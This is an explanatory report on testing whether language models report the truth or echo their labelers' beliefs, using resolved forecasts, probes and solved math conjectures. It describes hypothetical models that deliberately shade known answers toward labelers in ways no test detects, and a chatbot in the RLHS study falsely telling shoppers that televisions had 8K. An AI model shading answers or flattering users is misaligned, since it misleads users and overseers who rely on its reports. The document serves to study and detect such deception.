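A tester can reduce the confusion by adding evidence available at labeling time to the equation, such as a candidate's lead in the polls. For some questions, a historical frequency would work. *Agentic Forecasting* calculates such frequencies from data from before each question was asked, and gives "yes" a starting probability of 0.23 on questions about whether a count from the conflict database ACLED will rise. With these variables included, b covers only the part of the labelers' belief that the recorded evidence doesn't explain. But labelers also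 use evidence that nobody recorded, and a model may have picked up the same evidence from its training text.

The third and fourth rows are more worrying. The model in the fourth row has enough information to determine every answer, but it reports 0.68B + 0.32Y. If the labelers give "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the answer is "no", it reports 0.48 when it could have reported 0. Its coefficients match those of an honest model that has one imperfect signal and reports all the information it has.

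This simple kind of shading leaves a clue. The model gives 0.80 only when the labelers say 0.7 and the answer is "yes", and it always gives 0.80 then. Everything to which it gives 0.80 therefore happens, so a calibration check would show that it is underconfident. But an honest model can be underconfident too, and a more elaborate form of shading leaves no clue. A model that has every answer could calculate its reports as though it had only the 80% signal, and as though that signal were wrong on one question in five. It would then give 0.903, 0.632, 0.368 and 0.097 just as often as the honest model, and the same share of its answers would come true. No analysis of M, B and Y alone could tell these two models apart, so the tester has to change what the labelers believe or change whose beliefs the model learns from.

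### Training copies on different labelers

People often disagree about the same question, and a tester can use their disagreement as a ready-made change in belief.

1. Ask two labelers to record beliefs about the same questions, and decide at random whose labels will train which copy of the model.
2. Train two identical copies on the same questions in the same order, each on one labeler's beliefs.
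3. Ask both copies a new set of questions on which the two labelers have also recorded beliefs.
4. Compare the difference between the copies' answers with the difference between the labelers' beliefs, by fitting M₁ − M₂ = d(B₁ − B₂).

Both copies face the same outcome and had the same evidence before training, so subtracting one answer from the other cancels the effects of both. Suppose one labeler gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.5. Two belief-tracking copies will differ by 0.2, so d = 1. Two copies that know the answer and shade it as in the table will differ by 0.68 × 0.2, or about 0.14, so d = 0.68. Two honest copies will agree however much they know, so d = 0.

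If labelers could choose their questions, one copy might receive all its medical labels from a doctor and the other from someone guessing. The copies could then differ because one had learned more about medicine. Assigning the questions at random prevents a systematic imbalance of this kind, and repeating the experiment with several pairs of labelers reduces the effect of chance imbalances. The tester could use small groups instead of individuals, but two large random groups would hardly differ in their average beliefs.

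Even honest copies won't agree perfectly, because labels carry some information about the world and two training runs rarely produce identical models. To measure how much disagreement comes from the training runs, the tester can train another pair of copies on the same person's labels, changing only the random elements of training.

A d near zero doesn't prove that the copies track the truth. Both may have learned to simulate a typical person, whom they know from the human writing in their original training, rather than their particular labelers. They would then agree with each other and make the same mistakes. Checking the copies' answers against the outcomes helps detect this, because copies that simulate a typical person should predict the outcomes no better than typical beliefs do. The strongest result would be a d near zero and a c well above zero, with B as the average belief of many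 people.

If the tester can't retrain the model, they can instead vary what it is told about its audience. The tester supplies all the evidence, then says that the graders think "yes" is very likely or, in another version of the prompt, very unlikely. An honest model might reasonably treat the graders' opinion as evidence, as it would a crowd's forecast. The tester can avoid this by explaining that the graders were chosen because they hold that opinion. Since people with either view could be found for most questions, the graders' opinion then gives almost no evidence about the answer, and a truth-tracking model shouldn't change its own. This tests counterfactual invariance directly, but it only detects deference to the beliefs described in the prompt. A model could ignore these and still reproduce beliefs it absorbed in training.

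### Choosing among representations inside a model

A model's answer might differ from what it represents internally, so a tester may also want to examine the representation. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers, called a direction, with weights chosen to make the sum high for true statements and low for false ones.

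The usual way to train a probe is to show it statements that people have labeled true or false, which brings back the original problem. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, avoid human labels by using logical consistency instead. They turn each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and look for a direction that gives the two statements opposite values. If p₁ and p₂ are the probe's probabilities that each is true, training minimizes

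(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could satisfy the first by always setting both probabilities to 0.5. The second term is 0.25 in that case but 0.01 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

A direction that represents what people believe can pass this check just as well as one that represents the truth, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. Later experiments by other researchers found that methods of this kind sometimes find some other prominent feature of the text instead. The method may therefore produce several candidate directions, and someone has to choose among them.

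In 2022, Collin Burns proposed a way to identify which of a model's features represents its own beliefs. He expected that a future model, much more capable than people, would represent only a few truth-like features, perhaps "what a person would say" and "what I believe". On questions too hard for people, the first should be near 50/50, because a person would not know the answer, while the second should be confident if the model knows it. The feature that is confident on these questions would then be the one that represents the model's beliefs.

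One objection was that people are often confident when they are wrong, especially if someone has deceived them, so a simulated person could be confident too. Burns answered that the tester can choose questions on which people have no real opinion.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, mostly agreed with Burns but saw a different difficulty. He thought that if the truth has a very simple representation, such as a single direction, other truth-like features wouldn't be much of a problem, because answers calculated to look true would be more complicated. But he was less sure why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims in ordinary language so simply. He thought the main question was whether it is simpler for a model to report the truth than to use its knowledge to give whatever answer training rewards. He put the chance that it is, at least for some time after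 models surpass people, at more than 50%. Burns put the chance that his own version of the hypothesis is true at about 75–80%.

Later-resolved questions improve on Burns's test in one respect, though they can't settle how simply a future model would represent the truth. His test looks for a direction that gives confident answers, but those answers can be wrong, for example if the direction represents what an overconfident commentator would say. Once the outcomes are known, a tester can check whether the answers were correct. The tester doesn't need questions on which people are evenly split. Any candidate direction can replace M in the regression, and one that represents the model's additional knowledge should have a higher c than one that represents human belief. If the model has no additional knowledge, the candidates will have similar values of c.

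The same comparison can show whether a model's stated answer leaves out something it represents. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes on a forecasting model's activations recovered well-calibrated confidence, while the model's stated probabilities were overconfident. Overconfidence alone doesn't show that the model was deferring to anyone.

### Why surprising items can't be used alone

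Surprising items seem ideal for choosing among candidates, but a model can get all of them right just by contradicting the labelers. The table compares three models by their average Brier score:

| Model's answer | All 1,000 questions | 300 surprising items |
|---|---|---|
| The labelers' belief, B | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Honest estimate with the extra signal | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| The opposite of the labelers' belief, 1 − B | 0.37 | 0.09 |

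The contrarian model does worst overall but easily does best on the surprising items. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with a part that a forecaster could know and a part due to chance. A forecast that used the knowable part perfectly had a mean squared error of 0.67, and the same forecast with 2.5 deliberately added had an error of 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61, so the biased forecast looked better.

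The dilemma disappeared in their simulations when chance played a small enough part. Chance probably plays too large a part in later-resolved questions for that to happen, because these questions are useful precisely when the evidence at labeling time left a lot unsettled.

Giving surprising items extra weight, instead of discarding the rest, causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose each surprising item counts three times. A forecaster who agrees with the labelers that "yes" has a probability of 0.7 would get the best expected score by reporting 0.7 / (0.7 + 3 × 0.3), or about 0.44. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even sorting forecasts by outcome introduces a bias. In our example, the labelers' average belief was only 0.58 on the 500 questions that turned out "yes", which makes the labelers look too cautious even though they were perfectly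 calibrated.

Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping by forecast instead. A tester can safely select all the questions to which the labelers gave 0.7, or all those on which they were nearly undecided, because this selection doesn't depend on what happened later. Within each group, the surprising items are informative when compared with the others. The coefficient c makes this comparison, and it is 0 for the contrarian model.

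Probes need particular care because either end of a direction could mean "true". The method of Burns and colleagues doesn't determine which end does, and for simplicity their evaluations used whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions. A tester who did this with the 300 surprising items would read the direction for human belief backwards and find it right every time. To avoid this, the tester should use ordinary questions that people answer reliably to decide which end means "true", then keep that reading for all the questions resolved later.

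## What have resolved forecasts shown?

Forecasting questions are the easiest to find among questions answered only after labeling, because several websites collect dated probabilities from people and later publish the outcomes. Researchers have used these questions to compare models with human crowds and to train models on outcomes instead of human judgments. They designed most of these experiments to measure or improve forecasting, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether a model tracks the truth or people's beliefs.

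### How platforms record what people believed

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people estimate the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. The site combines their estimates into a community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent estimates (Spiro, 2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*). It keeps the history of this forecast, so a tester can look up what the crowd believed while the question was still open.

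In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a given event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and costs 70 cents, the traders' combined belief is roughly 70%, although prices can reflect other things too, as with the futures contracts in Kuttner's study. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a market on whether the AI model Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced that it would arrive just after 4 July, and the probability implied by the price jumped to 95–99%. A belief taken from a market therefore needs a date. The paper's own test set has 1,610 questions, drawn from 322 markets at five dates each.

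Researchers can also survey people for their forecasts. ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions, has answers from an average of 49 members of the public per question and eight superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. As Alur and colleagues note, nobody can collect such answers once the outcomes are known. A test set without human forecasts made beforehand can measure a model's accuracy but can't show whether the model follows human opinion.

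### Do models make the crowd's mistakes?

Spiro gave 568 Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and at least 20 people had forecast each one. The models saw each question and its background but no news articles.

The crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, and the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. On 154 questions all three models were right with extreme confidence, which suggests that the outcomes were in their training data. Without those questions, the crowd scored 0.100 and the models scored between 0.212 and 0.248. Excluding them is a little unfair to the models, because it removes extremely confident answers only when they were right. A model that reproduced the crowd's forecasts would have matched the crowd's score, so these models weren't reproducing them accurately.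 They could still have been reproducing the beliefs of less careful people.

Spiro's main finding is that the three models made similar errors, where an error is the model's probability minus the outcome. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs. Spiro says it is typically 0.1 to 0.3 between individual people, and concludes that the three models behave like one forecaster with some noise added.

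This correlation is weaker evidence of shared beliefs than it seems, because both errors are measured against the same outcome and include the part of it that neither forecaster could predict. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors. In the thousand-question example, the errors of the honest model with the extra signal would still correlate at about 0.82 with the labelers' errors.

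Spiro also compared the models' errors with people's errors by topic. On 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" by 0.250 on average. The models overestimated it by 0.249 on technology questions. Across five topics, the correlation between the two sets of average errors was 0.87. Spiro attributes the similarity to human biases that the models learned from their training text.

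If that is right, the models were tracking people's beliefs rather than the truth. But five topics are very few, and the shared outcomes could also explain the resemblance. If technology happened to advance more slowly than the evidence suggested, a model that tracked the truth would have overestimated it along with everyone else. For questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro lists one set of model errors for both periods, and most of the questions come from the earlier period, so the resemblance may have disappeared partly because the outcomes were no longer shared. The difference between the periods was also not statistically significant.

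Spiro had the crowd's beliefs (B), the models' answers (M) and the outcomes (Y) for the same questions, which is enough to fit the regression M = a + bB + cY. That regression would have separated the models' agreement with the crowd from their agreement with the outcomes, but the study doesn't report it.

Models could also have influenced the crowd. For 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd moved slightly toward the forecasts models later gave (a correlation of 0.20), mostly because it moved toward the true outcome. After controlling for the outcome, a 10-point difference between a model and the crowd was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points toward the model (margin of error −0.3 to 0.7). The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. Crowd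 forecasts recorded before late 2022 are safer from this influence, but a recent model's training data is more likely to include the outcomes.

### Does a model's forecast add anything to the crowd's?

Economists say that one forecast encompasses another if the second adds nothing once you have the first. To test this, one can look for the mixture of the crowd's forecast and the model's that best predicts the outcome:

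Y = (1 − w)B + wM + error.

Subtracting B from both sides gives

Y − B = w(M − B) + error.

The left side is the labelers' surprise and M − B is the model's departure from the crowd, so w measures whether outcomes tend to differ from the crowd's belief in the same direction as the model. If the model only adds random noise to the crowd's belief, w is 0. If the model is honest and has the labelers' evidence plus the extra signal, w is 1, because its departures predict the surprises one for one.

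The shading model from the last section, which knows every answer but reports 0.68B + 0.32Y, has a weight w of 1/0.32, or about 3.1, meaning it should have moved about three times as far from the crowd as it did. This model and the honest one had the same b and c but differ in w. The weight would still not reveal the more elaborate kind of shading, in which a model calculates its answers as though it had only the imperfect signal.

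Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater fitted this mixture for their forecasting system. In that system, several copies of a language model search the news independently, another copy looks for information to settle their disagreements, and a final step pushes the probability away from 50%. The researchers allowed only weights between 0 and 1, so any weight above 1 would appear as 1.

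| Questions | System's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Best mixture | Weight on the system (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |

The second row is more informative because mixing the system's forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone, even though the system by itself did worse. When the system's forecast differed from the market price by 10 points, outcomes differed from the price by about 3.3 points in the same direction on average. The rest of the difference was error, but a system that only repeated the market price would have had a weight near zero in the mix.

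The positive weight has other possible explanations. If the market was overconfident, a system that repeated the price but moved it closer to 50% would also get a positive weight. The tester could check this by replacing each price with the frequency of "yes" at that price, as described earlier. The system might also have picked up the beliefs of people who don't trade in these markets. And since the 1,610 questions come from 322 markets, they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 unrelated questions would.

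The weight of 0.87 in the first row looks better than it probably is. In a separate experiment on these questions, Alur and colleagues varied whether the model could see the market price and whether it could search the news:

| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The system's score of 0.075 in the mixture matches the score of the version that saw the price. If it was the same version, its forecast already included the price, so mixing the price in again should add little.

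In the second experiment, the price alone scored 0.096, which was better than the model's score when it saw the price but couldn't search. Its departures from the price made its forecasts worse without search but improved them with search. The model therefore didn't just defer to the crowd in either case, but it had good reason to disagree only when it had fresh evidence. *Forecasting Future Language (2026)* similarly reports that, on markets about which words company executives will say on calls with investors, combining the market's probability with the forecast of a model that had seen it predicted outcomes better.

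Some scores directly reward agreement with the crowd. Alur and colleagues also ran their system on markets that were still open, so the outcomes could not have leaked. On the 64 markets that soon closed, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference too small to be conclusive. For the 1,750 that stayed open, they used the market price in place of the missing outcome. Prices are usually informative, so this is a reasonable rough check of forecasting quality, but a model that only tracked the crowd's beliefs would get a perfect score.

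In a 2024 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), the combined forecasts of 12 models were about as accurate as a human crowd's on 31 Metaculus questions. Matching a crowd's accuracy doesn't show that a model tracks the truth rather than people's beliefs, because a model can do so by copying the crowd.

Alur and colleagues also noticed that language models hedge, for example by giving a probability of 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.85. They suspect that RLHF causes this. Hedging affects the test even though it differs from deferring to a crowd, because a model that halves its distance from 50% halves both b and c. Alur and colleagues correct for hedging by multiplying the log odds by √3, which turns 0.8 into 0.92. A tester could apply a similar correction before fitting the regression, provided they estimate its size from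 other questions.

### What a forecasting model represents

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained on resolved questions, was overconfident. The model gives a short answer and its confidence that the answer is right. When it stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

The probe on the model's activations had an average calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With either method, a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time. So the stated confidence already contained what the probe could find about which answers were right, and only its scale was off.

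The result was different for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model. The probe ranked the right answer higher 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's stated confidence. The difference remained after the researchers removed cases in which the probe could have picked up a probability from the model's reasoning. This model's activations contained information about its accuracy that was missing from its stated confidence. Deference to human opinion could conceivably explain this, but a model may simply be bad at putting its uncertainty into numbers.

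The study also tested whether the written reasoning shows where a forecast comes from. In 1,303 trials, the researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt. The stated probability changed by more than five percentage points in 460 trials, but in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it does when the same prompt is rerun. If one of the articles had reported what experts expected, the model could have followed the experts without its reasoning showing it. In 78.5% of those 107 cases, though, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast.

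Adding a fabricated article had a more visible effect. The model changed its forecast and openly cited the article on 81% of 489 questions. False evidence can also fool a model that tracks the truth, so this result reflects the model's gullibility more than whom it defers to.

In a last experiment, the researchers had a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning. It gave its usual answer on 67% of the questions, and reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the answer it gave without reasoning was wrong, the model usually didn't give the right answer any serious probability. It seems the model didn't know the right answer, because a model that knew it and withheld it should still have given it serious probability, unless it hid the answer at this stage too.

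These experiments can't provide values of b and c. Another model generated the questions from news articles, so no crowd had forecast them. The probes learned to predict whether the probed model's answers were correct, not whether they matched anyone else's.

### Training on outcomes instead of judgments

One way to avoid training on labelers' beliefs is to wait for the outcome and train on that. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label* with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the tool that generated their data.

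They started with dated news articles and set a cutoff date for each question. A program used only articles from before the cutoff to write a yes-or-no question about a later event. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later articles to decide what had happened, and the researchers discarded questions it couldn't settle with high confidence. This left 5,120 questions for training, with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025.

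For each question, the model reasons about the earlier articles and gives a probability p. Its reward is the log score,

y log(p) + (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is the outcome. Like the Brier score, the log score is proper, but it punishes confident errors more severely.

The model makes four attempts at each question, and training compares each reward with the average of the four. Suppose the attempts give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. The rewards are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22, with an average of −0.81. Training makes the reasoning behind the last two attempts more likely and that behind the first two less likely. This may reward a lucky guess on one question, but over thousands of questions, reasoning that leads to accurate probabilities should earn higher rewards.

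Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on 500 more generated questions and 293 questions people wrote for Metaculus, all with forecasts dated February 2025 or later. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier score | Generated: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
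| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| The same, median of seven attempts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The improvement on Metaculus, from 0.247 to 0.179, is large, and it extends to questions from a different source than the training data. But the model started out barely better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

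Part of the improvement is better calibration, which doesn't require new knowledge. A gap of 0.218 between probabilities and frequencies adds at least 0.218², or 0.047, to the Brier score, and a gap of 0.104 adds at least 0.011. If the actual contributions are close to these minimums, calibration accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

The model may also have learned how often the answer is "yes". On about 1,500 Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues found that using the overall frequency of "yes" as the forecast for every question scored 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models that saw only the question scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast. Turtel and colleagues don't report this baseline or the Metaculus crowd's score.

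Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models on about 52,000 questions with short free-form answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They avoided yes-or-no questions because bad reasoning reaches the right answer to these about half the time and training then reinforces it. Their model gives an answer and a probability q that it is right, and one part of the reward is

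1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected reward is p². Chandak and colleagues found that using this reward alone discouraged exploration on hard questions. The formula suggests this is because finding a better answer adds little reward when p is low. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10, for example, adds less than 0.01 to the expected reward. They therefore added a second reward for being right, which adds another 0.05 in this example. Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse.

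After training, their 8-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025. It also became better calibrated on tests unrelated to forecasting. The training questions had no human forecasts, so this comparison also lacks a crowd forecast.

### Why a better score isn't enough

Better forecasts alone do not show that a model has stopped tracking belief. Training might move a model from reproducing a typical person's vague opinion to reproducing that of a well-informed crowd, and its score would improve because such crowds are usually right. In the thousand-question example, if a model went from answering 50% to repeating the labelers' beliefs, its score would improve from 0.25 to 0.21 without the model learning anything the labelers didn't know.

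The missing comparison is a second copy of the model that learns from human forecasts. Both copies would see the same questions and the same news, but the reward for the second would use the crowd's dated forecast B in place of the outcome:

B log(p) + (1 − B) log(1 − p).

This is highest when p = B. The tester would then ask both copies new questions and compare their values of c. If training on outcomes makes a model less dependent on human belief, the first copy should have the higher c.

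The two copies won't always differ, even in theory. Let J be the information the model has about a question. The best answer for the first copy is E[Y | J] and for the second E[B | J]. If the crowd used its own information I perfectly, so that B = E[Y | I], and I includes everything in J, then

E[B | J] = E[E[Y | I] | J] = E[Y | J].

The copy trained on outcomes should learn to give the same answers as the copy trained on the crowd's forecasts. It can do better only if the model knows something the crowd didn't, or if the crowd made poor use of what it knew. The comparison therefore needs questions on which the model could beat the crowd, and the weight of 0.33 on Alur and colleagues' system suggests that such questions exist.

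Human forecasts do have one advantage as labels, because a single outcome is a very noisy guide to how likely an event was (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*). If an event had a 70% chance, its outcome is recorded as 1 or 0, and the expected squared error of that label as an estimate of 0.7 is 0.21. A crowd forecast of 80% would have a squared error of only 0.01. Lee and colleagues therefore favor market forecasts when there are few similar questions to learn from and outcomes when there are many.

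The number of questions needed depends on whether the crowd repeats its mistakes. Over N similar questions, the noise in the outcomes shrinks to 0.21/N. If the crowd is always ten points too high, its squared error stays at 0.01, and the outcomes become the better guide after 21 questions. If the crowd is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, its errors also average out, and it may remain the better guide. Outcomes are therefore most useful for correcting consistent mistakes, which are the ones a belief-tracking model can learn.

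Lee and colleagues also describe a compromise that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024. A forecast counted as right if it fell between the market's probability and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market's probability was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as right. This rule makes training more stable by protecting the model from the noise in single outcomes, but it does so by rewarding belief-tracking. A model that always repeated the market's probability would always be marked right, and a model with good reason to forecast 95% in this example would be marked wrong.

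### Feedback after the consequences

The same idea can apply to advice, where a user's satisfaction often depends on what happens later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared feedback given right after a conversation with feedback given after its consequences. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products. Only the chatbot has access to each product's features, so, like the system that guards the diamond in the SmartVault, it has information its evaluator lacks.

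For most of the training data, a larger language model played the shopper and judged pairs of conversations. In one version it judged them as soon as it had decided whether to buy, and in the other only after seeing in a simulation whether the product met its needs. The researchers scored the shopper's actual outcome as −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

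When feedback was immediate, satisfaction rose during training while the shopper's real results worsened, eventually falling below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper needed, though neither did. When feedback came after the outcome, satisfaction and results improved together, and the chatbot truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K.

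Liang and colleagues then tried the trained chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result for the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, so a developer who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The ratings people gave after learning the outcome differed clearly between the two.

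Unlike the forecasting studies, this experiment compares training on judgments made before and after the outcome while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. It is good evidence that the timing of feedback can determine whether a model misleads people. It doesn't directly test learning from human labelers, since a model supplied the training feedback. The outcomes, such as whether a television had 8K, were also simulated, but as with real outcomes, nothing the chatbot said could change them.

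Even after the outcome, feedback is a judgment by someone who knows only part of what happened. In the main version of the experiment, shoppers learned whether the product they chose met their stated requirement, and those who bought nothing learned nothing more. A chatbot could satisfy these shoppers by being honest about what they would find out, and would have no incentive to mention a defect they would never discover.

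## What do unsolved problems and unpublished results add?

Most forecasts concern events that are still unsettled at labeling time. But an unsolved mathematical problem already has an answer, and a finished experiment already has a result, though only the experimenters know it until publication. A model could therefore, in principle, notice what other experts missed.

### What mathematicians have put on record

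William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled researchers three times on whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. In the first poll (Gasarch, 2002), 61 of 100 respondents said that the two classes differ. That share rose to 83% (126 of 152) in 2012 and to 88% (109 of 124) in the third poll, which appeared in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*.

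The format explains some of the change. People answered the first two polls in their own words, and 22 people in the 2002 poll said they didn't know. The third poll used an online form with "yes" and "no" boxes, and nobody said they didn't know.

The share of people who vote for an answer also doesn't measure how likely they think it is. If all 124 people had thought it only 60% likely that P and NP differ, all 124 would have voted that they differ. A tester needs each person's own probability, but Gasarch asked only which answer they thought was right.

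He did separate people known to have thought seriously about the problem from everyone else:

| Question | Experts answering "yes" | Others answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does P equal NP? | 1% | 13% |
| Can a computer quickly solve without randomness whatever it can quickly solve with it (P = BPP)? | 98% | 60% |
| Can a computer quickly tell whether two networks have the same structure? | 70% | 40% |
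| Can a computer quickly factor whole numbers? | 31% | 35% |

The second and third rows would suit the experiment in which two copies of a model learn from different labelers, because the two groups hold quite different beliefs about the same fact.

So far, the polls have recorded more beliefs than there are outcomes to check them against. In 2002, 17 people wrongly expected an answer on P versus NP by the end of 2019, but that was an ordinary forecast about timing. The Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, may now have an outcome but no poll to compare it with. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of it in October 2026. Two people in the 2019 poll had named it as the open problem they most wanted to see solved, but Gasarch didn't ask whether people thought it was true.

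### Conjectures that went the other way

Recollections of what people believed are weaker evidence than a poll taken before the answer was known. In 1946, Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems, conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture. They probably had, but the article appeared after the disproof, when people's memories of what they had expected may have changed. The only belief it dates to before the disproof is Erdős's own.

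The record is better for a problem about coloring graphs. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges, and coloring it means giving joined points different colors. Suppose that, for any n points of an infinite graph, deleting a few of the edges among them leaves a graph that needs only two colors, and that the number of deletions required grows very slowly with n. Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi asked in a joint paper whether the whole graph could still need infinitely many colors, and suspected that it could, however slow the growth. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colors are enough if the number of deletions grows slowly enough.

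Astra also disproved a 1931 conjecture by Erdős, who called the problem "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) meet this condition, and the largest of them is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Earlier mathematicians had found sets whose largest number is about 0.22 times 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

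These are real surprises, but a tester couldn't calculate their size because nobody attached a probability to any of the three conjectures. The surprise would be −0.6 if Erdős was 60% sure and −0.95 if he was 95% sure. The conjectures also record the beliefs of one to three people rather than those of a whole field.

Choosing conjectures because they failed also repeats the mistake of testing only on surprising items. In *Guess Which Way?*, Lipton (2024) cites the four-color theorem as one of many results that people guessed correctly before anyone proved them. A tester would need to include those too. The wording of a problem is also not a reliable indication of what people believed. Adamczewski and Bloom's collection includes three conjectures about how many colors are needed to color the plane so that points one unit apart have different colors. The conjectured numbers are exactly 5, exactly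 6 and exactly 7, so no one could believe all three.

### Problems settled since 2025

Open problems have been solved much more often since AI systems began to solve them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public database of Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine counted 565 solved and 652 open in 2026. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, before most of the AI results, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved".

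The largest attempts of 2026 had very different success rates:

| Attempt | Problems tried | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Team led by Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 new solutions, 9 forgotten ones found |
| Second DeepMind team, May | 353 | 9 statements settled |
| FrontierMath Erdős, August | 68 | 2 settled within the budget, 5 over all attempts |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372 groups of results |

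FrontierMath Erdős, from the research organization Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Five models each attempted every conjecture once, with a budget of $300 per attempt. Astra settled two and the other four settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. Two of its five results are the disproofs described above, and the other three are proofs.

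The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the October release. The manuscripts include companion arguments and alternative proofs as well as main results, so they settle far fewer than 722 questions.

A database may also list a solved problem as open because nobody has noticed the solution. In December 2025, two hobbyists used GPT-5.2 to solve Problem 333. A few hours after they posted the proof, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. An expert who guessed at this problem in 2025 wouldn't have known the answer, but a model might have read it. A tester therefore has to search the literature before treating a problem as unsolved at labeling time.

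### When an AI system supplies the answer

Suppose a tester asks a model whether a conjecture is true, and the only evidence of the outcome is a proof by the same model. If the tester accepts the proof without checking it, the model's answer M and the recorded outcome Y are the same by construction. The regression M = a + bB + cY then gives c = 1 even if every proof is wrong. The tester therefore needs to establish the outcome with a check that doesn't rely on the model's own judgment.

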